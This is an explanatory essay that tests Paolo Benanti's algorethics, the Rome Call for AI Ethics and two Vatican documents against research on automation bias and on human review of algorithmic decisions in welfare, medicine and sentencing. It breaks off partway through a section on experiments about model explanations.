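# Algorethics and religious proposals for making human oversight of algorithms effective

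## Why a human signature may not be human judgment

Algorethics is a programme for building ethical criteria into the design and governance of algorithms. Its best-known advocate is Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian. Other religious texts address many of the same issues, including the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles from 2020, and two Vatican documents from 2025 and 2026. A recurring worry in this writing concerns the software that courts, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use to score people or recommend what to do about them. A person signs the result and has formally made the decision, but the software may already have determined the outcome.

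The usual safeguard is human oversight, meaning a person's power and duty to check, correct, override or stop an automated system. The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject each recommendation. To make the reviewer's judgment count, religious writers have proposed systems that can explain their results, reviewers who understand the system, manageable caseloads, a right for affected people to contest the decision, and a named person who answers for it. These proposals have to work with the way reviewers actually behave, and psychologists have been studying how people treat a machine's advice since well before the present wave of AI.

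### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone who acts on the system's wrong advice makes an error of commission, and someone who overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission.

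Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was plainly unsafe for them. In three scenarios the students had no alerts and knew it. In three the software flagged the unsafe drug. In the other three it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alarm over a safe one.

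Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the drug, they missed it 77.8% of the time, considerably more often than with no software at all. When the software raised a false alarm, they withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

These figures are uncomfortable because the students had the means to avoid the errors. They could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong, that they should always double-check, and that the reference should prevail wherever the two disagreed. There are still reasons for caution. The participants were students, and the software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it gave any alerts, presumably far more often than a hospital would tolerate.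 The false alarm and the missing alert also came together, so a student who had just dealt with one warning may have assumed that the problem was solved.

Experience helps doctors resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist and its errors were frequent, so these percentages should not be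 applied to a working clinic.

People defer to algorithms partly to save effort. Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes on aviation, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to work through all the evidence they have. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, people defer more readily when the output is harder for them to check themselves.

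The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists users' belief that a system's judgment is better than their own as one cause of automation bias, and a good record strengthens that belief. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) discusses a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may still leave fewer errors overall, but the reviewer becomes less likely to catch those that remain.

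In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, explained both complacency and bias as problems of how people allocate attention. On this account, someone with several things to watch gives the least attention to a machine that seems reliable. This is probably not the full explanation, because researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, points out. Interruptions and more complex cases also made no significant difference to the students in the prescribing experiment.

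Reviewers do not always defer to algorithms. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot built on a large language model prepared assessments before the consultation. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what a physician does when the assessment is wrong, because the comparison pools all the cases.

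### What policies ask of reviewers

Governments have meanwhile made the human reviewer a central safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals that call for human oversight, by which he means human judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, on the model of Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and ten of those concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families under investigation for child neglect. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer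 should be able to disagree, understand the system, and weigh all the relevant information.

Green then compared these demands with the evidence on how people behave, and found that people are mostly unable to meet them. An agency can escape the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. When people do have discretion, they tend to use it badly. Police in London were free to reject the matches of a live facial recognition system, but judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green's main objection to requiring "meaningful" input is that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

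The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because the machine does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

He finds a similar problem in the law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway.

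Green concludes that oversight policies give the public a false sense of security and shift blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. He would have agencies publicly justify the algorithm itself before adopting it. The evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion might suggest, and he reports some of the exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also treats how far design and training could improve oversight as an open empirical question.

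Three years later, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This technical briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation. It defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a person's presence alone is not enough. Most of its first half goes through twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed, with a case for each. Two concern the technology, seven the interaction between people and technology, and three the operators' behaviour. The table lists them in that order.

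| Flawed assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the expected conditions | Fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists with wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | HART, a reoffending score used by police in Durham, England |
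| Operators have the authority to decide | England's exam-grading algorithm, 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Poland's profiling of job seekers |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians choosing antidepressants |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | IBM Watson for Oncology |
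| Operators know what to do | A partner-violence risk score in the Basque Country |
| Operators are able to do the task | Fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme |

The Durham case comes closest to a signature without judgment. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed HART's score. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the scholar Ben Wagner, and suggests that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone.

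Other rows in the table have little to do with automation bias. England's exams regulator used a grading algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its outside advisers had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, so greater vigilance would not have helped them. The EDPS also cites a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so even an attentive reviewer can leave an injustice in place because the employer prefers it.

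### Two Vatican documents

Catholic teaching approaches the problem by focusing on the person who decides. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, dated 28 January 2025, is a note on artificial and human intelligence from two departments of the Holy See, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication, but the dicasteries' prefects and secretaries signed it. The dicasteries wrote it especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and hoped that others would read it too.

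*Magnifica Humanitas* carries more weight because it is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name. It is Leo XIV's first, according to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the press bulletin that released the text on 25 May. Both documents have authority for Catholics, but neither binds a court, a hospital or a software company. They can therefore change how reviewers work only by persuading people, or through laws and contracts that adopt their ideas.

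In paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries hold those who use AI responsible for the power they delegate to it, and tell them to be "careful not to become overly dependent on it for their decision-making". In paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV discusses the ready-made answers that AI supplies and their apparent objectivity. Each text comes closest to automation bias in these paragraphs, though neither paragraph uses the term. Leo XIV's two phrases fit the psychology of that bias rather well, because a ready-made answer saves effort and an answer that looks objective encourages more trust than the system's record justifies.

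In paragraph 46 of the Vatican note, the dicasteries call for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and ask users to take care. The students in the prescribing experiment were told to be careful and still followed the alerts, which suggests that such instructions have a limited effect. The warning is sound moral advice, but an institution that relied on it as a safeguard would have little reason to expect many more errors to be corrected.

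In paragraph 200, Leo XIV sets a higher standard of "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". He wrote this about lethal force, so applying it to benefit claims or loan applications extends it. The extension is appealing because each adjective names something a signature can lack. Self-awareness is the most interesting of the three because Green cites evidence that judges and others change how they decide under an algorithm's influence without recognising it. If so, a reviewer could sincerely report having used independent judgment and be mistaken.

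### A thousand recommendations

An invented example helps define "effective" oversight. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer must sign every one. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Reviewers also overturn some good recommendations, so the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations they miss plus the good ones they overturn.

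| Reviewer | Wrong ones corrected | Good ones overturned | Errors left | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 30 | 70 | 60% |
| Complacent | 15 | 5 | 90 | 15% |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Each of the three reviewers produces 1,000 signatures, and their paperwork would look much the same. The complacent reviewer agrees with the system 98% of the time and the alert one 91%, and neither rate looks suspicious when the system is right 90% of the time. Someone who audited only the overrides would even prefer the complacent reviewer, who is right in 15 of 20 overrides, while the alert one is right in 60 of 90. An auditor can tell them apart only by knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is often hard to find out outside an experiment.

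A high catch rate is not enough either. A reviewer who corrected 60 wrong recommendations but overturned 70 good ones would leave 110 errors, compared with 100 if every recommendation were rubber-stamped. This is roughly Green's complaint about discretion, which holds only where there is a right answer to compare with. A judge who departs from a risk score out of mercy may worsen the prediction and still decide well. The dicasteries, quoting Francis in paragraph 94 of their note, insist that algorithms must not exclude mercy or the hope that people can change.

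With that reservation, every proposal for making the reviewer's judgment count raises three questions. Does it help the reviewer catch a larger share of errors before the decision takes effect? Does it repair errors afterwards? Or does it only settle who is to blame?

A proposal that turned the complacent reviewer into the alert one would prevent 20 of the 90 errors. An appeals procedure would leave the catch rate at 15%, but if 30 of the 90 people with wrong decisions appealed and won, only 60 errors would stand. Those 30 people would still have lived with a wrong decision in the meantime. A rule that named the reviewer as the responsible person would, by itself, leave all 90 errors in place. It might do more if reviewers checked harder because they expected to answer for mistakes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect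 the size of automation bias.

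## Paolo Benanti's algorethics and the Rome Call

Paolo Benanti teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He belongs to the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that relates Catholic teaching on human life to new questions in science and law. He is also scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, the non-profit that promotes the Rome Call. He has advised Italy's economic development ministry on a national AI strategy, and in October 2023, according to the foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), the UN Secretary-General appointed him to a new advisory body on AI. His ideas have therefore reached officials and technology companies as well as Catholic readers.

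### Where algorethics comes from

The word "algorethics" dates from 2018, according to the description of ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a recorded lecture that Benanti gave for the University of Notre Dame. In the lecture, Benanti said that algorethics is a new chapter of ethics, not a new ethics, and that people have to write this chapter and machines have to execute it.

The lecture begins with the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that technical objects arrange power among people. Winner's example was Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of modern New York. According to the story, Moses wanted Jones Beach for the white middle class, so he had the bridges over the parkway leading there built two feet lower than the standard. Buses could not pass under them, which kept away people without cars. Benanti acknowledges that critics dispute whether this was Moses's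 real reason, but he keeps the general point that a bridge can enforce a policy without drivers noticing. Software that ranks benefit claims for investigation similarly determines whose file gets a second look before any official has formed a view.

Benanti also discusses authority. In *Intelligenza artificiale e biotecnologie alleate dell'uomo*, a talk published in 2020, he imagines a man who cannot decide whether to marry Marta or Maria. Once the man would have asked an oracle or the head of the family, and after Rousseau he would have asked his heart. Soon he will ask a digital assistant, which has recorded his pulse at every meeting with each woman and will tell him that his odds are better with Marta. Benanti calls this a religious approach to data. He adds that societies have always set priests, doctors and judges apart, and that doctors and judges owe their standing to a public commitment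 to look for the best solution they can find, although nobody supposes they are infallible. He asks whether a machine that replaces them for the sake of efficiency is doing the same thing.

That is a reason to want a person in the decision even if the person is no more accurate than the software. Green's evidence mostly concerns how well people judge and correct predictions, so it does not undermine this reason. But the reason also sets a demanding standard, because a doctor who signs without looking has not kept the commitment either.

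Benanti uses psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, effortful thinking (System 2) to explain why people stop looking. He illustrates the first with the tennis player Jannik Sinner returning a serve and the second with Garry Kasparov at the chessboard. Repetition and a clear display make a claim feel familiar and true, which keeps people in System 1. He suggests that conversational AI could therefore act as a "system zero" that triggers only System 1. ANSA's *Benanti, l'Ia terzo incomodo tra Sinner e Kasparov* (2024) reports a talk in Rome where he made the same point, citing as evidence our habit of giving in to shopping suggestions based on online profiling.

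How people shop is weak evidence of how judges and doctors make decisions. The prescribing experiment is better evidence, because the students followed wrong alerts even though they could look up every drug. Still, "system zero" describes a tendency, and some people resist it. In the clinic trial described earlier, physicians with a chatbot's help produced notes much like everyone else's.

### Turning values into numbers

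Benanti gives his most concrete account of the programme in *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR. He argues that software decides on the basis of numerical values, so a moral principle has no effect on it until someone expresses the principle in a form the software can process. Algorethics would therefore contain "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines". He also wants independent bodies to certify these systems, and he asks whether the "black boxes" that copyright protects should become transparent "crystal" ones.

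The translation is harder than the phrase suggests. Suppose a welfare office wants an impartial fraud score for two towns with 100 claims each. Twenty claims are fraudulent in the first town and ten in the second. The score flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones in both towns, so an honest claimant is equally likely to be flagged in either town.

| | First town | Second town |
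|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest claims flagged | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 33% | 53% |

The office has treated honest claimants equally by one measure and unequally by another. A flagged person in the second town is more likely than not to be innocent, so an official who assumes that a flag means the same thing in both towns will wrong more of the people there. With these rates of fraud, an imperfect score cannot equalise both measures and still catch the same share of fraud in each town. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to write into the table, and "impartiality" does not settle the choice.

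Some Italian philosophers reject the premise of algorethics. Pianca (2023) argues that trying to attribute an ethics to algorithms is insufficient and doubtful, partly because it confuses the algorithm, an abstract procedure, with the computer program that applies it. *Le illusioni della continuità uomo-macchina (e dell'algoretica)* argues that no one can make AI human-centred if that means giving it an understanding of the world and a moral agency like ours.

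Benanti claims less than that. He tells SIR that machines will never be conscious, and he compares our relationship with AI to the one rescue workers have with their dogs. In his account, the values belong to the people who write them down, which greatly weakens the second objection. Pianca's distinction is a bigger problem for him, because an office can write a good rule at the level of the procedure and then fail to carry it into the program, through a bad dataset or a badly chosen cut-off.

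In his 2022 book *Human in the Loop*, Benanti does address that level. He asks who paid for a dataset, why they made it, whether the people in it agreed to its use, whether they can withdraw their consent and who will keep it up to date. These are good questions that a company could answer in writing, but they all concern work that ends before the reviewer receives a case.

### A machine that reports its own doubt

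One of Benanti's suggestions does involve the reviewer directly. When SIR asked how anyone could put ethics into a machine, he suggested, as "a possible model", that designers "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into it. When in doubt, the machine would ask a person to validate its decision, and the two would look for the best solution together. He does not specify how much doubt should trigger the request, or what should happen when the machine has none. Read literally, his proposal would let those cases through without human review.

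A reviewer with a thousand files cannot study them all in a day, and would do better to concentrate on the two hundred where the system's recommendation is least certain. To identify them, the system would need to give each recommendation a confidence score, which estimates the chance that it is right. Engineers call these scores calibrated if, over many cases, about 90% of the recommendations scored at 90% turn out to be correct, and likewise for other scores.

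The prescribing experiment allows an indirect test. Its software also marked some cases for attention, although its alerts concerned dangerous drugs and not the software's own confidence. Correct alerts helped the students, but when an alert was missing they did worse than with no software. If their error rates stayed the same whatever the software's quality, it would have to flag about 41% of the unsafe drugs before the students did better with it than without it. Below that level, the reassurance from unmarked cases would cause more errors than the alerts prevented.

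The 41% is only a rough guide. People check a reliable system less, so the rates would probably change and push the figure up. The figure also leaves out the harm from false alarms. Benanti's version might do less damage here than an ordinary alert, because a message that the machine is unsure gives the reviewer no particular answer to follow, while a message that a drug is dangerous does.

Babylon Health's symptom checker, one of the cases the EDPS lists, shows the danger of relying on software to alert a human when one is needed. It missed heart attacks in the patients who most needed a doctor.

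### Why confident errors get through

Suppose again that 100 of the thousand recommendations are wrong, but that the system now marks 200 as doubtful and sends them to a reviewer, who accepts the other 800 unread. With time to study the 200, the reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones among them, like the alert reviewer in the earlier example. The number of errors corrected then depends only on how many of the 100 wrong recommendations the system marked as doubtful.

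| Where the doubt falls | Wrong ones among the 200 | Corrected | Wrong ones among the other 800 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the errors | 80 | 48 | 20 | 48% |
| At random | 20 | 12 | 80 | 12% |
| Mostly on correct recommendations | 5 | 3 | 95 | 3% |

The first system helps a great deal. Its reviewer corrects 48 errors by reading 200 files, while someone who stays alert through all thousand corrects 60. With the second system, the same diligent person does slightly worse than the complacent reviewer, who corrected 15. With the third, even a conscientious reviewer is almost useless. The reviewer would find it hard to tell the three systems apart, because each marks 200 files as doubtful and presents the other 800 as reliable.

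Good calibration does not remove the problem. In the first row, 780 of the 800 unread recommendations are right, so a system that reported 97.5% confidence in each of them would be well calibrated. Twenty people would still receive a wrong decision that nobody had read. That may be acceptable for sorting post, but it is very hard to accept for prison sentences.

A system can be confident and wrong for fairly ordinary reasons. It may treat a kind of case that was rare in its training data as a familiar one. If its training data includes unjust past decisions, it will reproduce them with high confidence. The file it is processing may also contain false information. If an employer reported the wrong earnings for a claimant, the record looks normal, and nothing in it would lower the system's confidence.

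Benanti himself gives the best argument for this limit. In the 2020 talk he says that data are a map of reality, and that a map with nothing left out would be as complicated as the world and useless. It follows that no amount of data will produce a perfect choice, and that software can express doubt only about what its data include. The data may omit a claimant's recent bereavement or a judge's sense that a young man has changed, and the confidence score then covers a narrower question than the one the reviewer has to decide.

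The cut-off for doubt also affects costs, since a lower one sends fewer files to reviewers and saves wages. The organisation that pays the reviewers will usually set it. By Winner's reasoning, which Benanti adopts, the cut-off is comparable to the low bridges because it determines who gets a human being to consider their case. An organisation that used doubt signals responsibly would also have to send reviewers a random sample of the confident cases and publish how many were wrong. The results would show which row of the table the organisation was in. A compulsory pause before accepting a recommendation has the advantage of not relying on the machine's confidence.

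People would be expected to follow a recommendation less readily when the screen shows low confidence. An experiment on displayed confidence also needs to test whether people shown high confidence in a wrong recommendation catch fewer of those errors than people who see no score. An average over all cases can hide that loss behind gains elsewhere.

### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) presented algorethics to companies. The short document has sections on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles. Its first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano for the Italian government.

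The wording of the principles has changed and is bolder in places on *The call*, the RenAIssance Foundation's public web page for the document, than in the text that the five people signed.

| Principle | Text of 2020 | Foundation's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all, so that everyone can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
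| Responsibility (on the web page, Accountability) | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

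The 2020 text and the web page differ even more in the commitment they describe. In the 2020 text, the sponsors express their "desire to work together" to promote "algor-ethics". According to the web page, signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles.

The Call also uses "algorethics" more loosely than Benanti did in the interview, where it meant translating values into machine language. In the Call it refers to the ethical use of AI as the six principles define it, together with "ethics by design", or considering ethics from the start of an algorithm's development. The principles do not mention the person who has to approve a system's recommendations, and nothing in the Call requires that this person have time, training, or permission to disagree. The closest passage asks signatories to consider a "duty of explanation", under which systems would give individuals information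 about the logic behind a decision. The Academy expects this to make computer-aided decisions "more valid", but experiments are needed to show whether explanations do that for reviewers.

In *Join Us*, the RenAIssance Foundation asks organisations that sign the Rome Call for concrete commitments to apply its principles, help recruiting other signatories, publicity, and reports on their initiatives. It also wants them not to have adopted policies incompatible with the Call. It does not specify a format or deadline for the reports, name an auditor to check them, or set a penalty for signatories that break their commitments. In return, it offers membership of a network and a mention on its website.

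### Who has signed, and what changed

The Call's supporters have been good at recruiting new signatories. Eight universities signed at a summit at Notre Dame in October 2022, and the Call became an interreligious document on 10 January 2023, when Paglia signed for the Catholic side with Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah also signed, on behalf of Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Francis received them and, according to the RenAIssance Foundation, hoped that "algor-ethics" would become more present in technical solutions as well as in public debate.

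Benanti ended his keynote by questioning how far good engineering can go. He argued that a weapon is no less dangerous for being well made, and that knowing what a car's brakes look like does not tell a driver how to drive. In his view, the most important question is where the car is going. He concluded that open procedures and reliable products are not enough without agreement on the purpose, and asked for ethical guardrails. This is in slight tension with the Rome Call, whose first principle is transparency and whose fifth is reliability. It fits well with Green's proposal that an agency should justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, because both men would settle the purpose before any reviewer starts work.

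The network company Cisco joined the Rome Call in April 2024, and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Anglicans soon after, as Vatican News (2024) reported. That July, 16 religious leaders signed in Hiroshima, and IBM (2024) reaffirmed its commitment on that occasion. The chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce in October. In March 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation presented an agreement with the UN's University for Peace.

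Signatories that changed how their staff check an algorithm's recommendations because of the Call are much harder to find. The foundation's report for October 2022 to October 2023 covers the Notre Dame summit, the interreligious signing, Benanti's UN appointment, a video series that Microsoft's president promoted, and a research paper on AI and migration. It contains no case of a changed review procedure. This is weak evidence that no signatory made such a change, because the report describes the foundation's activities, not its signatories'. A bank or a hospital might also have improved its reviews without announcing it, or done so more because of the law than the Call. Still, the foundation asks endorsers to report their initiatives, and it would have a strong reason to publicize a changed procedure.

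Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, welcomed the Rome Call as something that "complements" the company's existing principles, according to TelecomDrive's *Qualcomm signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. His comment suggests that the Call's effect may be small because it may not require companies to do anything different.

The objection is that the principles are too vague to break and that nobody would enforce them anyway. For example, the principle that "AI systems must be able to work reliably" sets no error rate. A firm whose reviewers approved every recommendation in three seconds could still sign on to all six principles.

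The Call's defenders have two replies. RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) records Paglia telling the first signatories that they were at a starting point, and that companies that joined were making a commitment that would affect their costs. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) reports that his successor, Renzo Pegoraro, insisted when Salesforce signed that the task was "translating ethics into practice" and not just stating abstract principles. The first reply was fair in 2020, but it has become less persuasive with each year that passes without a published example. The Call never claimed that signatures were sufficient, though. It describes legal regulation as "in some cases" indispensable and asks for new forms of it where a technology, such as facial recognition, puts human rights at greater risk.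 A voluntary statement can prepare people to accept a law, and it may be more reasonable to judge the Call by whether it does this than by what companies have done on their own.

### Ethics, law and friction in 2026

Benanti's own position in 2026 relies less on voluntary commitments. He argues that ethics cannot belong to company boards and that AI needs democratic regulation. He also describes human decision as a layer of friction that protects against despotism.

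Apart from improving accuracy, a human reviewer can provide friction, meaning the ability to slow or block a decision. A government that wants to do something cruel through ten thousand officials needs most of them to go along with it. Some will refuse, and others will delay or leak. An automated system removes that obstacle. On this view, reviewers are valuable because they can refuse, even if they rarely do and are no better than the software at prediction.

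Refusal can also do harm, because officials can obstruct a fair rule or, like the American judges in Green's evidence, use their discretion unequally. Friction requires officials who sometimes refuse, so a police force that habitually follows a score, as Durham's did, creates very little of it.

Friction is also in tension with Benanti's earlier idea of a machine that asks for help when in doubt. That design removes people from the cases in which the machine is certain, and a despotic order would probably be one of them. If a government instructed a system to cancel the benefits of everyone from a disfavoured region, the system could identify those people with high confidence and would not refer the decision to anyone, even though such cases most need friction. Combining the two ideas would mean that high confidence never exempts a whole class of serious decisions from human judgment, however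 efficient the exemption would be.

In paragraphs 106 and 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV treats both abstract ethics and the "alignment" of machines, the effort to make AI systems act on the values and goals that people intend, as insufficient. The first criticism applies to any list of principles that is not put into practice, including the Rome Call's. The second comes close to the technical half of algorethics, since a table of values in machine language is an attempt at alignment, and if a perfectly aligned system would not be enough, a perfect table would not be either.

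A contributor to SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) nevertheless expected the encyclical to build on algorethics. The contributor observed that popes had already spoken often about AI, and that the claim that it must serve the person had become almost inevitable. The contributor thought the encyclical would matter, and would not set algorethics aside, if it showed what protecting a person means once technology mediates knowledge, decisions, relationships, memory and desire. Benanti could accept most of this, given what he told the signatories in 2023 about destinations.

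Most of the programme concerns the system. The tables of values, the questions about datasets, the outside certifiers, the crystal boxes and all six principles apply to those who build or buy software. The reviewer appears mainly in Benanti's diagnosis, where "system zero" aptly describes what happens to people who read fluent answers all day, and in the idea of friction. The signal of doubt is his only remedy that reaches the reviewer, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the machine that sends it.

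The programme can still be worthwhile despite this, because preventing errors is better than catching them. Suppose that better data and independent certification cut the wrong recommendations from 100 in 1,000 to 50, and that the reviewer, now more trusting, corrects only two of them. The catch rate falls from the complacent reviewer's 15% to 4%, but only 48 wrong recommendations get through instead of 85. The second office is therefore preferable, but those 48 people are worse placed in one respect, because the office's certificate and better record make it harder for an official to believe that the system has made a mistake.

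## Requiring systems to explain themselves

An official who trusts a certified system needs some reason to suspect that a particular recommendation is wrong. An explanation might provide one, since an official who reads why the software recommended refusing a claim may notice that the reason is bad. Most religious statements about AI include a requirement of explicability, meaning that the people who use a system, or whom its results affect, can get an explanation of those results. Researchers have tested on several thousand people whether explanations help.

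### What the religious texts ask for

The Pontifical Academy for Life's Rome Call requires systems to be explainable "in principle", which is ambiguous. The phrase may mean "as a firm principle", or it may mean "in theory", which would excuse any company that finds explanation impractical. The RenAIssance Foundation's stronger wording, "understandable to all", removes this loophole, but it makes success depend on the audience as well as the system. A formula that a statistician follows easily would fail if claimants could not follow it.

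The Academy's "duty of explanation" covers a system's purpose and objectives as well as the logic behind a decision. Under this duty, a benefit claimant could learn why the software had flagged her and whether the office had bought it to find fraud or to cut spending.

The Vatican's dicasteries ask for transparency in *Antiqua et Nova* to reduce biases and unintended side effects, but they concede in paragraph 44 that it is hard to achieve. Very deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal settings, make it difficult to understand how a system arrived at its solution. They add in paragraph 45 that such systems sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that even the designers understand these systems only in part.

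A demand for transparency is in tension with these admissions. One solution would be to exclude opaque systems from serious decisions and use simpler ones. Another would be to accept explanations that do not fully describe how a system works. The dicasteries do not choose between these options in the paragraphs on transparency, but the choice matters a good deal to the reviewer because different kinds of explanation have very different effects.

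### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose a benefits office's software recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit because her income is above the limit. The office could explain the recommendation in three ways to the official who has to sign off on it.

| Kind of explanation | What the official sees | How it might expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the model | The formula that the software applies to every claim | The official realises that the formula handles this type of claim badly |
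| Reasons for one result | "Recent rise in income" as the main factor | The official finds the factor irrelevant or implausible |
| Evidence to check | Her March payslip, with the amount marked, beside the income limit | The official compares two numbers |

An account of how the model works takes the most effort to use, because the official has to work out how the formula applies to the claim. A list of reasons is quicker to read but gives the official nothing to compare it with. Evidence lets the official reach a conclusion without trusting the software. Real screens often combine the three, but researchers have tested them mostly separately.

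### Seeing inside a simple model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether it helps to see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants could see these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

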